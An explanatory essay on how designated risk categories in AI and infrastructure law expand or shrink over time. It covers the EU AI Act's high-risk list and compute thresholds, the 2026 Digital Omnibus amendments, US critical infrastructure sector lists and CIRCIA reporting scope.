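# How designated risk categories in AI regulation expand or shrink over time

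## What a risk category is and how its boundary moves

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) usually place light duties or none on most systems. Heavier duties, such as testing, documentation and incident reporting, apply only within a designated category, meaning a class of systems, models, companies or sectors that the legal text singles out. The category's scope rule is the wording, list or number that determines what falls inside it. For example, a video game and a program that ranks job applicants may use similar techniques, but the scope rule determines which of them is subject to inspection.

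Legislatures amend these boundaries, regulators reinterpret them, and companies lobby over them. The technology also changes while the text stays the same. As a result, a category can come to cover far more or far less than its drafters intended.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument against putting the same duties on everyone, which is that duties should match the risk so that firms can afford to comply and keep innovating. Some categories therefore exempt small businesses. The US Fair Labor Standards Act, for instance, frees businesses with under $500,000 in yearly revenue from its record-keeping duties. Other categories help a regulator with a fixed staff inspect a few companies thoroughly instead of many superficially. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets, for example, count as "systemically important"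 and get closer supervision from the Federal Reserve.

Scope rules take four common forms, one of which is a list of uses. Annex III of the EU AI Act names high-risk uses in eight areas, such as employment, credit and policing. One entry, under the administration of justice, is helping judicial authorities to interpret the law. Whether software falls under such a list depends mainly on its purpose rather than its internal design.

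A numerical threshold compares a measured quantity with a fixed value. In AI law the quantity has mostly been training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products) poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Legislators like this measure partly because developers can estimate it before training and so know early whether the duties will apply.

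Lists of regulated sectors predate AI regulation. One permit program under the US Clean Air Act covers facilities in certain industries, such as chemical plants, if they can emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The threshold for all other facilities is 250 tons. Lists of critical infrastructure, such as energy and water supply, also divide the economy by sector.

Finally, a regulator can designate a particular company or model by name. The EU AI Act allows this for models below the compute threshold. Its Annex XIII lists other criteria for the regulator to consider, including test results, the size of the training data and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a specific model.

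### Covering too much and too little

Each of these forms misclassifies some cases because none measures danger directly. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver considers the US rule that nobody may fly a commercial airliner after turning 60. Diver supposes the policy behind it is that a pilot should retire once the expected cost of accidents exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. Age is only a stand-in for that comparison, so the rule will ground many pilots who could safely continue and may let others fly who should stop.

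A scope rule is over-inclusive when it covers things that do not pose the risk it targets and under-inclusive when it leaves out things that do, and the same rule can be both.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered** | Correct: an unfit pilot of 62 stops flying | Over-inclusion: a fit pilot of 62 stops flying |
| **Not covered** | Under-inclusion: an unfit pilot of 50 keeps flying | Correct: a fit pilot of 50 keeps flying |

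Shifting the cut-off mostly reduces one error by increasing the other. A limit of 55 would ground more unfit pilots, but also more fit ones. To reduce both errors at once, the rulemaker needs a better measure, and better measures have drawbacks. Diver compared the age limit with a ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident". That ban fits the aim closely, but people will interpret it differently. A third version used tables combining age, hours in the air, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors. It might sort pilots accurately, but it would be hard to apply.

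Compute thresholds have the same problem. Risk varies continuously, as Bommasani and colleagues note, while a threshold sets a single cutoff on whatever quantity people know how to measure. Training compute doesn't reflect how widely a developer distributes a model or what people do with it. Bommasani and colleagues would use it, if at all, as an easy first filter to find the developers that merit a closer look.

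### Precise rules and open standards

Lawyers call the age limit a rule and the "unreasonable risk" test a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or agency gives a standard its content afterwards. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, illustrates this with water pollution. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release, whereas a standard forbids "hazardous" releases and leaves a court to decide later which releases were hazardous. Writing the list takes more work at the start because somebody has to study the substances, but factories and judges can then simply consult it. Under the standard, they have to work out the answer themselves each time. Rules therefore suit conduct that recurs often in much the same form, such as dry cleaners disposing of their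 fluids, and standards suit conduct that varies a great deal.

More detailed laws also become obsolete more easily when circumstances change in unforeseen ways. *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, by Fon and Parisi, credits this point to Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). For example, a speed limit of 55 miles per hour may need revision when cars and roads improve, but a duty to drive with reasonable care does not.

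Fon and Parisi put these costs into one expression. Leaving out some secondary terms, the lawmaker chooses the level of detail *s* that maximizes

N·V(s, ω) − F(s) − N·C(s)

Here N is the number of times people apply the law, V is its value each time, F is the one-off cost of writing it, C is the cost of deciding a single case, and ω is the rate at which the law goes out of date. More detail raises V and lowers C each time people apply the law, but it also raises F. Faster change makes each extra bit of detail worth less. So a law should become more detailed when cases become more frequent, and less detailed when its field changes faster. When both happen together, the effects oppose each other, and the model does not determine in general which is larger.

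AI law is in roughly that position. Employers can run the same kind of hiring software on enormous numbers of applicants, which favours a precise list, but the software changes from year to year, which favours a standard.

Kaplow thinks people make too much of rules ageing, since lawmakers can revise them. Tax codes are very precise, and legislatures amend them often. Wansley (2015), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device*, is more pessimistic about health, safety and environmental rules. Outdated rules persist in these areas because agencies fail to act, rulemaking procedure has become more rigid, and agencies pay too little attention to priorities. Wansley proposes that agencies commit in advance to adopting a stricter rule once a private party credibly shows that its benefits have come to justify its costs. The two views are compatible, because how badly a precise scope rule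 ages depends a good deal on who can revise it and whether they have any reason to do so.

### The tiers of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, published in July 2024, uses both techniques. It bans some practices outright and puts its full product duties on high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). A system can be high-risk because of its use (Annex III) or because it is a product, or a safety component of one, under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. Certain other systems carry only transparency duties, and the Act leaves the rest unregulated. General-purpose models have separate duties, with an upper tier for systemic-risk models. Annex III works like a rule, and Article 6(3) adds something closer to a standard. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) explains that a provider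 can take its own system out of the Annex III class if it judges that the system poses no significant risk of harm.

### Eight ways to move the boundary

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, is the Act's first set of amendments and combines many kinds of change in one law. It has been in force since 27 July 2026.

The most visible way to widen or narrow a risk category is to add or delete an entry. The Omnibus added two banned practices, which cover AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The European Commission can add a high-risk use to Annex III without a new law, but only after finding that it is at least as risky as the uses already listed.

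Redefining a term can expand or shrink a risk category, and it attracts less notice because the list stays the same. The Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component", on which much of the Annex I route depends. An AI system now fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient does not count, even inside a regulated product. The European Union called the change a clarification and said the old wording risked stretching the high-risk class beyond what the risks justified. The list of products did not change, but fewer of the AI systems in them are likely to qualify as high-risk.

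Exemptions narrow coverage, and repealing one widens it again. How much an exemption narrows coverage depends on who applies it. Article 6(3) leaves the first judgment to the provider, who saves money by concluding that a system is harmless. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose their measurements to get a lower risk class. Diver's pilot example raises a similar problem, because an exception for healthy sixty-year-olds requires someone to define "healthy", which brings back every difficulty of the original rule. A milder kind of exemption lifts individual duties but leaves the system in its category. The Omnibus lets the Commission do this where a product-safety law already gives equivalent protection.

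Where a number sets the boundary, raising the threshold at which duties begin narrows coverage, and lowering it does the opposite. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have fallen inside the EU category but outside the American one. Raising a size limit below which companies get relief also reduces the rules' reach, because more companies qualify for relief. The Omnibus made this kind of change when it extended some of the Act's concessions for small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger ones.

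A boundary can also move without anyone changing the rule. A fixed threshold covers more cases if the quantity it applies to tends to grow. Inflation lifts more businesses over a $500,000 revenue line, and larger training runs lift more models over 10^25 FLOP. But the threshold can still miss capable models. Bommasani and colleagues point to rapid gains in the efficiency of training methods, which let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, and to the shift of computing effort from training to use. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more models that have become ordinary while missing a few that are dangerous.

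When one law borrows another law's list, its coverage widens or narrows as the other law changes. The AI Act's Annex I is a borrowed list, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that disagreement over it delayed the political deal on the amendments. The EU's machinery law, in turn, borrows from the AI Act. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the Commission must add requirements to the machinery law for AI systems that are high-risk under the AI Act because they are safety components. The narrower definition of "safety component" therefore also limits the machinery law's reach, without any change to the list of machines.

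Legislators can postpone a category's duties without changing what the category covers. The Omnibus moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, gives the delays as 16 and 12 months. A program that ranks job applicants can therefore be classed as high-risk before anyone has to meet the main duties for that class. For now, postponement has nearly the same effect as deleting the category, but the duties will apply from the set dates unless legislators postpone them again. One official reason for the delay was that the technical standards for providers were late. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament, the standards bodies had published one of them and were still developing the rest.

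Guidance, the last of the eight, changes how people read a scope rule and can widen or narrow it. It matters most where the text is an open standard, because an agency's published interpretation gives companies part of the certainty that a rule would have given them in advance. The phrase "significant risk of harm" in Article 6(3) leaves a lot for guidance to clarify. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in the Commission's documents, from its 2021 impact assessment to its 2025 guidelines, so two providers with similar products could apply the same words and reach opposite conclusions about whether their systems fall within the category.

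## Critical infrastructure lists: how sectors are added and ranked

Governments listed critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, long before they regulated AI. The American list is thirty years old, and for most of that time companies in listed sectors received help and had few duties, so they had little reason to stay off it. Congress has since attached a reporting duty to the list, and companies have started arguing about who it covers. The EU AI Act uses a similar European list to define part of its high-risk class.

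### How the American list grew

The US list goes back to Executive Order 13010 of July 1996, in which President Clinton named eight categories. The Federalist Society's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* lists them as telecommunications, electric power, gas and oil, banking, transport, water, emergency services and continuity of government. Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63) followed in 1998, and the Congressional Research Service (2001) counted twelve areas in it. The rise from eight to twelve overstates the growth, because the directive merged electric power with oil and gas and split emergency services into police, fire and medical services. Most of the areas it added were the federal government's own functions, namely internal security, intelligence, foreign affairs and defence.

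The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998) gave each designated sector a lead agency. Clinton told a senior official at each agency to find a counterpart in industry and work with them to assess the sector's weaknesses and draft a plan. He preferred owners to take part voluntarily and wanted agencies to regulate only if the market materially failed to protect the public.

The concept of critical infrastructure widened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress defined it as systems so vital that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. A 2002 White House strategy then added "key assets", such as monuments, whose loss would not endanger vital systems but might cause a local disaster or damage national morale. The next list, in Homeland Security Presidential Directive 7 (HSPD-7) of December 2003, had 13 critical infrastructure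 sectors and 4 kinds of key resources, according to *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006), a report by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Office of Inspector General.

DHS added critical manufacturing in 2008. In 2013, Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21) merged some older entries, leaving sixteen sectors. In January 2017, after Russian interference in the previous year's election, DHS made election infrastructure a subsector of government facilities. State election officials objected to what they saw as federal intrusion. DHS replied that designation meant priority for voluntary help and no new regulation. The number of sectors stayed at sixteen, but the list now covered voting machines and voter databases.

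National Security Memorandum 22 replaced PPD-21 in 2024 and kept the sixteen sectors. DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) still used them to schedule public meetings in *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Rulemaking; Town Hall Meetings* (2026). The number of sectors is a poor guide to how much the list covers, because it can fall when a president reorganizes the headings and stay the same when a new field is added.

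### The National Asset Database

A list of sectors does not identify which dams or banks matter, so DHS tried to settle that with an inventory of individual sites, the National Asset Database. It began in 2003, as the United States went to war in Iraq, when officials picked 160 domestic sites whose loss could kill many people or badly damage the economy. Congress pressed for a prioritised list, and the department expanded its own to 1,849 sites before turning to the states.

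The first request to states, in 2003, was for anything whose loss would be catastrophic in lives or money, with little guidance beyond some types of facility to consider. By February 2004 the combined list had 28,368 entries. A second request, in July 2004, was more specific, mentioning for example refineries with a capacity above 225,000 barrels a day and commercial centres holding more than 35,000 people. But DHS deliberately kept the criteria general so that states would send whatever they thought important, and it entered everything they sent except duplicates. By January 2006 the database held 77,069 assets.

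The inspector general found 1,305 casinos, 163 water parks and 4,055 malls and other retail sites among the listed assets. Commercial assets were the largest group, with 17,327 entries, compared with 2,963 for chemicals and hazardous materials. The entries from the first request included Old MacDonald's petting zoo, Bean Fest and the Mule Day Parade. The second request produced better entries, but they still included a doughnut shop, a casket company and the Apple and Pork Festival.

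The inventory also left out things that probably belonged in it. Some states submitted their schools, but Florida did not, even though its schools serve as shelters in natural disasters. Michigan Public (2006) reported that Indiana had more than 8,500 assets, 50% more than New York, which is unlikely to reflect anything about Indiana itself. One office had chosen the 160 sites using one test, but dozens of state and territorial governments submitted the later entries, and each interpreted the test in its own way. Some state officials told the inspectors that they would have preferred a short, accurate list. Several had not known that entries from the first request were in the database.

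DHS kept every entry because its officials wanted any possible target on file, so that analysts could match incoming intelligence to a place on the map. An extra petting zoo does little harm to that work, but it does more harm when the database is used to decide where to spend money, because somebody has to filter out the same irrelevant entries in every new analysis. The inspector general concluded that the database could not yet support decisions about resources.

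The report came out shortly after DHS had announced 40% cuts in security grants to New York and Washington, and CBS News reported that it added to anger in those cities. DHS replied that it had not used the list to allocate the money. If so, listing festivals and doughnut shops did not reduce New York's grant, but DHS had spent three years on an inventory that it was not using for one of its main purposes.

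### Attempts to rank what was on the list

In its second request, DHS also asked the states to mark which assets were important to the whole country. The database recorded 11,018 assets (14%) as nationally significant and 32,631 (42%) as not. The other 43% had no answer. In August 2005 the department approved a standard classification that gave everyone the same terms for types of asset, such as refineries and pipelines, but did not rank them by importance.

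DHS later ran a separate program to identify sites whose loss would have catastrophic national or regional effects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed it in 2022. Most of the CISA officials and all of the infrastructure stakeholders GAO interviewed doubted that the program was useful. Stakeholders said cyberattacks were among the most common threats they faced, but the list did not reflect this. Few states were still sending updates. Unlike the original list, which had grown too easily, this one was going out of date because few of its contributors saw any point in updating it.

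### When the list acquired duties

Congress gave the sector list legal force in March 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Once the implementing rule takes effect, a covered organisation will have 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Cleary Gottlieb's *US Cybersecurity Agency Proposes Regulation to Require Cyber Incident Reporting* explains that the act uses the sixteen sectors already listed in PPD-21. A presidential directive meant to organise cooperation thus came to set the outer limit of a legal duty. If the 2024 memorandum that replaced PPD-21 had changed the sectors, lawyers would have had to work out which list applied.

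Congress left CISA to decide which organisations in the sixteen sectors to cover. CISA's April 2024 proposal covers any organisation in those sectors that is too large to count as a small business or that meets a criterion specific to its sector. The size limits differ by industry. Those based on staff numbers range from 100 to 1,500 employees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA*.

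An organisation can be covered because it belongs to a critical sector, even if it runs nothing critical. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA proposes sweeping cyber incident reporting for U.S. companies* drew attention to this distinction. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) point out in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that the incident does not have to affect a critical system either. A large food manufacturer might therefore have to report a serious attack on its office computers that never reached the factory.

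CISA (2024) estimated that the proposal would cover 316,244 entities and cost $2.6 billion between 2023 and 2033, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion. The agency expected 210,525 reports over the same period. Even if no organisation reported twice, a third of those covered would file nothing. They would still bear costs, because the largest expense for industry is working out what the rule requires.

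CISA argues for a broad rule because one victim's report can warn other potential victims. When a report describes a newly exploited flaw, other organisations, including those outside the rule, can fix it before attackers reach them. This argument is strongest for informative reports about serious attacks. Commenters feared that CISA would instead receive a flood of low-impact reports, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

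At the agency's public meetings in June 2026, many speakers wanted it to drop the size test. This might shrink the rule less than they hoped, because small businesses are covered only under the sector criteria, and CRN, a technology trade publication, reported that 310,855 of the 316,244 covered entities would count as small. That count may not define "small" exactly as the size test does, but most of the entities would apparently remain covered.

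Dropping the size test would also leave a gap in oil and gas, even if the test covers too many companies in most other sectors. The proposal reaches oil and gas companies mainly through their size and has no criterion written specifically for them. In its February notice, CISA asked whether the test would cover the right companies in that industry, and what should replace it for dams, commercial facilities, and food and agriculture if it were dropped.

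The chemical sector had a different problem, because one of its criteria relied on an existing federal program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, whose legal authority had lapsed. CISA therefore asked for views on using the Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program to identify chemical facilities instead. An agency that uses another program's list doesn't have to compile its own, but it doesn't control whether that list continues to exist.

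CISA did not promise to narrow the rule's scope. Its officials kept asking critics for exact wording and objective criteria, according to Fein and colleagues. The agency had already missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and it sent a draft to the White House on 1 October 2026. The text was not public, as *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, also from Wiley, noted a few days later, so outsiders could not tell whether the scope had shrunk. The rule was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

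### Lists in Europe and Britain

The EU's 2008 directive on critical infrastructure covered only energy and transport. Two 2022 directives cover many more sectors, including health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. The Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive is about keeping essential services running through events such as floods and sabotage, while NIS2 is about cybersecurity. Under the CER Directive, each national government identifies which organisations are critical, so a company is not a critical entity merely because it works in a listed sector. This approach is narrower than CISA's proposal, but two governments can reach different conclusions about similar companies.

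Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The immediate benefit was government support in preparing for and recovering from serious incidents. Like PDD-63, the designation created no new legal duties by itself.

### How the AI Act borrows a list

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems that serve as safety components in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this in May 2026. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) interprets such a system as high-risk if the organisation using it is a critical entity under the CER Directive.

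As with Annex I, changes to another law, or decisions made under it, can therefore change which AI systems count as high-risk. Safety software used by a water company can become high-risk when a government identifies that company as critical, and a whole group of systems can stop being high-risk if legislators remove a sector from the CER Directive. The officials making such changes are probably thinking about floods and sabotage, and may not consider the effect on the makers of AI systems.

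This is awkward for those makers because their product's legal class depends on whether the customer is a critical entity. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a lobby group for business software companies, asked the Commission to require registration only when a provider actually knows that its customer is a critical entity and the customer has told it so. The complaint is reasonable, since a company selling off-the-shelf software may have no way to find out. But under the rule BSA proposes, a provider could avoid its duties because a customer kept quiet. Requiring critical entities to inform their suppliers would address the complaint without creating that loophole.

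### An example: cooling a data centre

Suppose an AI system controls the cooling in a data centre. The CER Directive lists data centre providers under digital infrastructure, but under the draft guidelines, point 2 applies only if the national government has identified this operator as critical, however bad a failure would be. The same software could therefore be high-risk in one data centre but not in another with a different operator.

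If the operator is a critical entity, the outcome depends on whether the cooling software is a "safety component", a term that the Digital Omnibus narrowed in 2026. According to Osborne Clarke, a component qualifies if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger the health and safety of people or property. The Commission wrote its examples for products under Annex I, but they help here. A smart thermostat that saves energy does not qualify, because a fault would cause only discomfort or a higher bill. Software that times lift doors may qualify even if its purpose is efficiency, because a fault could injure someone.

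The risk from cooling software seems similar to that from a thermostat, as long as separate controls prevent dangerous overheating. Without those controls, the risk seems closer to that from lift doors, because a fault could start a fire or destroy equipment.

Recital 55 of the AI Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. One of its examples is fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres. Everyday cooling control does not seem to fit this description, because a data centre cannot run for long without cooling. A system that only detects dangerous heat and shuts down equipment fits it well.

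| What the AI system does | Operator identified as critical | Operator not identified |
|---|---|---|
| Saves energy, while separate controls prevent overheating | Probably outside point 2 | Outside point 2 |
| Runs the cooling alone, with no independent protection | Arguable either way | Outside point 2 |
| Detects dangerous heat and shuts down equipment | Probably high-risk | Outside point 2 |

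The first two rows could describe identical software, differing only in what else the operator has installed. BSA wants such backups to count when a system is classified. It argued that a system analysing water pressure in a city's network should fall outside point 2 if it only advises and does not control distribution or replace required safety controls. That example is hard to defend, because the other example in Recital 55 is a system for monitoring water pressure. BSA's general point about backups is stronger, since a fault that another system reliably catches is less dangerous. Yet BSA also told the Commission that providers may not be able to see their customers' backup plans. If backups count, a provider could not classify its own product without knowing how each customer has set up its site.

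## How the EU's list of high-risk uses was written

The cooling software in the last example could not have been high-risk under the first version of Annex III, because the infrastructure entry left out digital infrastructure. The European Commission proposed that version in April 2021 as part of the AI Act. National governments and the European Parliament later added digital infrastructure and rewrote much of the rest of the list.

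### From a two-part test to a list

The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 set two conditions for calling an AI system high-risk. The system had to operate in a sector where serious harm was likely, such as healthcare, and the particular use had to be risky too. Software that books hospital appointments would meet the first condition but normally not the second. The White Paper made an exception to the sector condition for recruitment, because employers in every sector hire people.

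Pingen (2023), in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes the 2021 proposal as a follow-up to the White Paper, but the Commission had changed how it identified high-risk systems. It now named eight areas and listed particular uses within each. A system was high-risk if its provider intended it for a listed use, so nobody had to make a new judgment about whether the sector or use was dangerous. In Kaplow's terms, the Commission had replaced something close to a standard with a rule.

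The sector condition did not disappear completely. The eight areas no longer determined which systems were high-risk, but they still limited additions to the list. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) pointed out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Commission could add uses within these areas but could not add a ninth.

### The evidence behind the entries

The Commission proposed to judge each use by the likelihood and severity of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, taking into account how opaque and complex AI systems are. Its impact assessment supported the choices largely with cases where something had gone wrong. In 2018, for example, a Finnish tribunal barred a credit company from using certain statistical methods to score applicants. The British Home Office stopped using a program that sorted visa applicants after allegations that it discriminated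 by nationality. Another system in Britain, which used speech recognition to detect cheating in English tests, reportedly led to the wrongful deportation of up to 7,000 people. An Amsterdam program that estimated children's risk of reoffending used their postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic origin.

The list included credit scoring, migration control and policing. Documented cases of harm are good evidence that these harms happen, but they do not show how often they happen or how one use compares with another. The cases also come only from areas that someone had already investigated. The proposal did not list life and health insurance, although a bad score can harm an insurance customer as much as a borrower.

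The Commission listed some uses as high-risk instead of banning them. Campaign groups wanted bans on predictive policing, on AI that allocates welfare benefits, and on AI in border control. The Commission concluded that requirements for transparency, accuracy and human oversight could control the danger of these uses without losing their benefits.

Gasiola and colleagues write that the legislator and the Commission set the Act's risk levels through an abstract assessment. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but there is no obvious unit for comparing a wrongly refused asylum claim with a gas leak.

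Some abstraction is unavoidable, because a list's writers must judge a use in general before knowing how a particular product behaves. Gasiola and colleagues also accept that choosing a method is a political decision. A published method would still have let outsiders check why the list included one use but not a similar one. The Parliament tried to fill this gap in 2023 by proposing that an EU office develop an "objective and participative methodology" for adding uses to the list. The final Act gives that task to the AI Office.

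### Two rounds of rewriting

The Council of the European Union, in which national governments negotiate EU laws, began redrafting the list in 2021. The Council reports that eighteen governments sent written comments before the first partial redraft. In December 2022, ministers adopted the version in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). That version deleted three uses, added two and adjusted others, according to the Council's summary.

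The Parliament mostly widened the Commission's list. EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, prints the two versions side by side. The Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the final text followed in 2024.

| Area | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
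|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, live or afterwards | Kept remote identification | Widened to other biometric identification; added inferring personal traits, including emotions; excluded identity checks | Remote identification, sorting people by sensitive traits, emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Road traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity | Added critical digital infrastructure | Added critical digital infrastructure, and rail and air traffic where no sector law applies | Digital infrastructure added, but not rail or air |
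| Education | Admission and assessment | Reworded both entries | Added choosing a person's level of education and detecting cheating in tests | Includes both of the Parliament's additions |
| Employment | Recruitment, including job advertising; promotion, dismissal, task allocation, monitoring | Narrowed advertising to targeted advertising, and task allocation to allocation by behaviour or traits | Made the same two changes; added decisions on starting employment | Includes both narrower wordings |
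| Essential services | Public benefits, credit scoring, emergency dispatch | Added life and health insurance | Added life and health insurance, sorting emergency calls and patient triage; exempted fraud detection | Includes all of these additions and the fraud exemption |
| Law enforcement | Seven uses, from lie detectors to crime analytics | Deleted deepfake detection and crime analytics | Deleted deepfake detection and two entries on predicting crime | No deepfake detection or crime analytics; some crime prediction remains |
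| Migration and borders | Lie detectors, risk assessment, document checks, asylum claims | Deleted document checks | Added identifying people at borders and forecasting migration | Identifying people added; no document checks or forecasting |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges research and apply the law | Dropped research | Added administrative bodies, dispute resolution, influencing voters and social media recommendations | Research restored; dispute resolution and influencing voters added |

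The Commission's list had 21 entries, the Council's 19 and the Parliament's 27, and the final list has 25. The Parliament's count is slightly inflated because it split the infrastructure entry in two. It also removed two policing entries, but this would have made the law stricter, because the Parliament wanted to ban predictive policing altogether. The final Act bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits and lists other individual risk assessments as high-risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, the biometrics entries apply only where the law permits the use.

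The Council and the Parliament both wanted critical digital infrastructure on the list, and it stayed. Both also wanted to list life and health insurance, but they worded the entry differently. The Council's version covered risk assessment and pricing, with an exemption for small companies' own tools. The Parliament's version covered decisions about who could get insurance. PYMNTS, a trade publication, reported that the choice of insurance uses was a "heated topic" in the Council while the Czech presidency was making last-minute changes. The final text uses the Council's wording without the small-company exemption. It therefore covers software that sets a diabetic's life insurance premium, even if the insurer never refuses anyone, but not software that prices car insurance.

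The Commission's list included police software for detecting deepfake video or audio, but the Council and the Parliament both deleted that entry. Errors by such software could matter a great deal, for instance if a detector labelled a genuine recording as fake and a suspect lost an alibi. But all four versions of the list included police systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence. A detector that investigators use for that purpose may still be high-risk, so the deletion probably removed less than it appears to.

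Only the Parliament proposed the entries on influencing voters and on social media recommendations. The first covered systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but not tools that only help a campaign with its logistics. The second covered systems that recommend content to users on social media platforms that count as "very large" under the EU's Digital Services Act. The final list includes the first entry but not the second.

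The Commission had earlier rejected a ban on microtargeting voters because it expected the Digital Services Act to address the problem. The same reasoning may explain why the proposed entry for recommender systems was dropped, since that law already requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their recommendations. However, the voter entry covers only systems intended to influence votes, so it would miss a recommender system that was designed to keep people watching but shifted votes as a side effect. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had raised a similar problem with the proposed ban on manipulative AI, noting that few sellers would admit to a manipulative purpose.

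### ChatGPT and the general-purpose tier

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 52* sets out the test of intended purpose. The test works for a program sold to rank job applicants, but badly for a chatbot that can rank applicants, write poems and explain tax law. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five days after the date on the Council's text and six days before ministers adopted it. Recruiters could now use a product for a high-risk task even though its maker had never offered it for recruitment.

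Lawmakers already knew about this gap. In 2021, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that sellers could avoid the manipulation ban by offering general-purpose systems for customers to configure. The Council's text had a separate title on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared. It would in effect have extended the high-risk category by applying some of its requirements to general-purpose systems, but it left the details to a later measure, after a consultation and another impact assessment.

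Public concern about AI grew after ChatGPT's release, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024). The Parliament then proposed more immediate duties for developers of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Developers would have to register each model and describe its data sources, abilities, limitations and foreseeable risks, including any they could not reduce. They would also have to report the computing power and time used in training. For generative systems such as ChatGPT, the Parliament added duties to disclose AI-generated content, guard against illegal content and publish summaries of copyrighted training data.

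The final Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. The European Parliament says the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Open-source models are exempt from some of the chapter's duties. The Parliament had wanted developers to report training compute on a registration form. The final Act uses training compute to determine which models are presumed to belong in the upper, systemic-risk tier.

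The duties that come with a high-risk label would not have fitted "general-purpose chatbots", although adding them to Annex III would have been simpler. For example, a provider must show that its training data suit the system's intended purpose. This is a sensible demand for a hiring program, but a general model has no single purpose to check its data against.

The separate chapter on general-purpose models supplements Annex III. If a company builds a hiring product on a general-purpose model, the product is high-risk and the model's developer has its own duties. An employer that repurposes a general chatbot in a way that makes it a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties. This closes part of the gap in the law, but a manager who pastes a hundred CVs into a chatbot may not know that doing so could have legal consequences, and a regulator is unlikely to find out.

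### Missing harmful uses and catching trivial ones

Critics argue that lists like Annex III miss harmful uses that nobody thought to name. A private landlord, for example, might use software to reject tenants based on their social media posts. The list covers credit scoring and public benefits, but the software appears to fall under neither, even though losing a home can be worse than being refused a loan.

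Defenders of the list may reply that the Commission can add uses, and that other laws apply in the meantime. This is a reasonable answer for the landlord's software, because housing could fit under essential private services. It is weaker for a use outside all eight areas, which would need a new law. The Commission also weakened the point about other laws when it made its case for the AI Act, arguing that data protection, consumer and discrimination law mostly act after the harm, and that victims often do not know an AI system was involved.

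The opposite complaint is that the list covers too much ordinary software. In *More Than Meets The AI*, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) objected that the Commission's definition of AI would bring in a broad range of programs. The definition applies before the list does, so a program that is not AI cannot be high-risk under Annex III, whatever its use. The Commission had included statistical approaches and search and optimisation methods, so a fairly simple credit formula could have qualified as AI.

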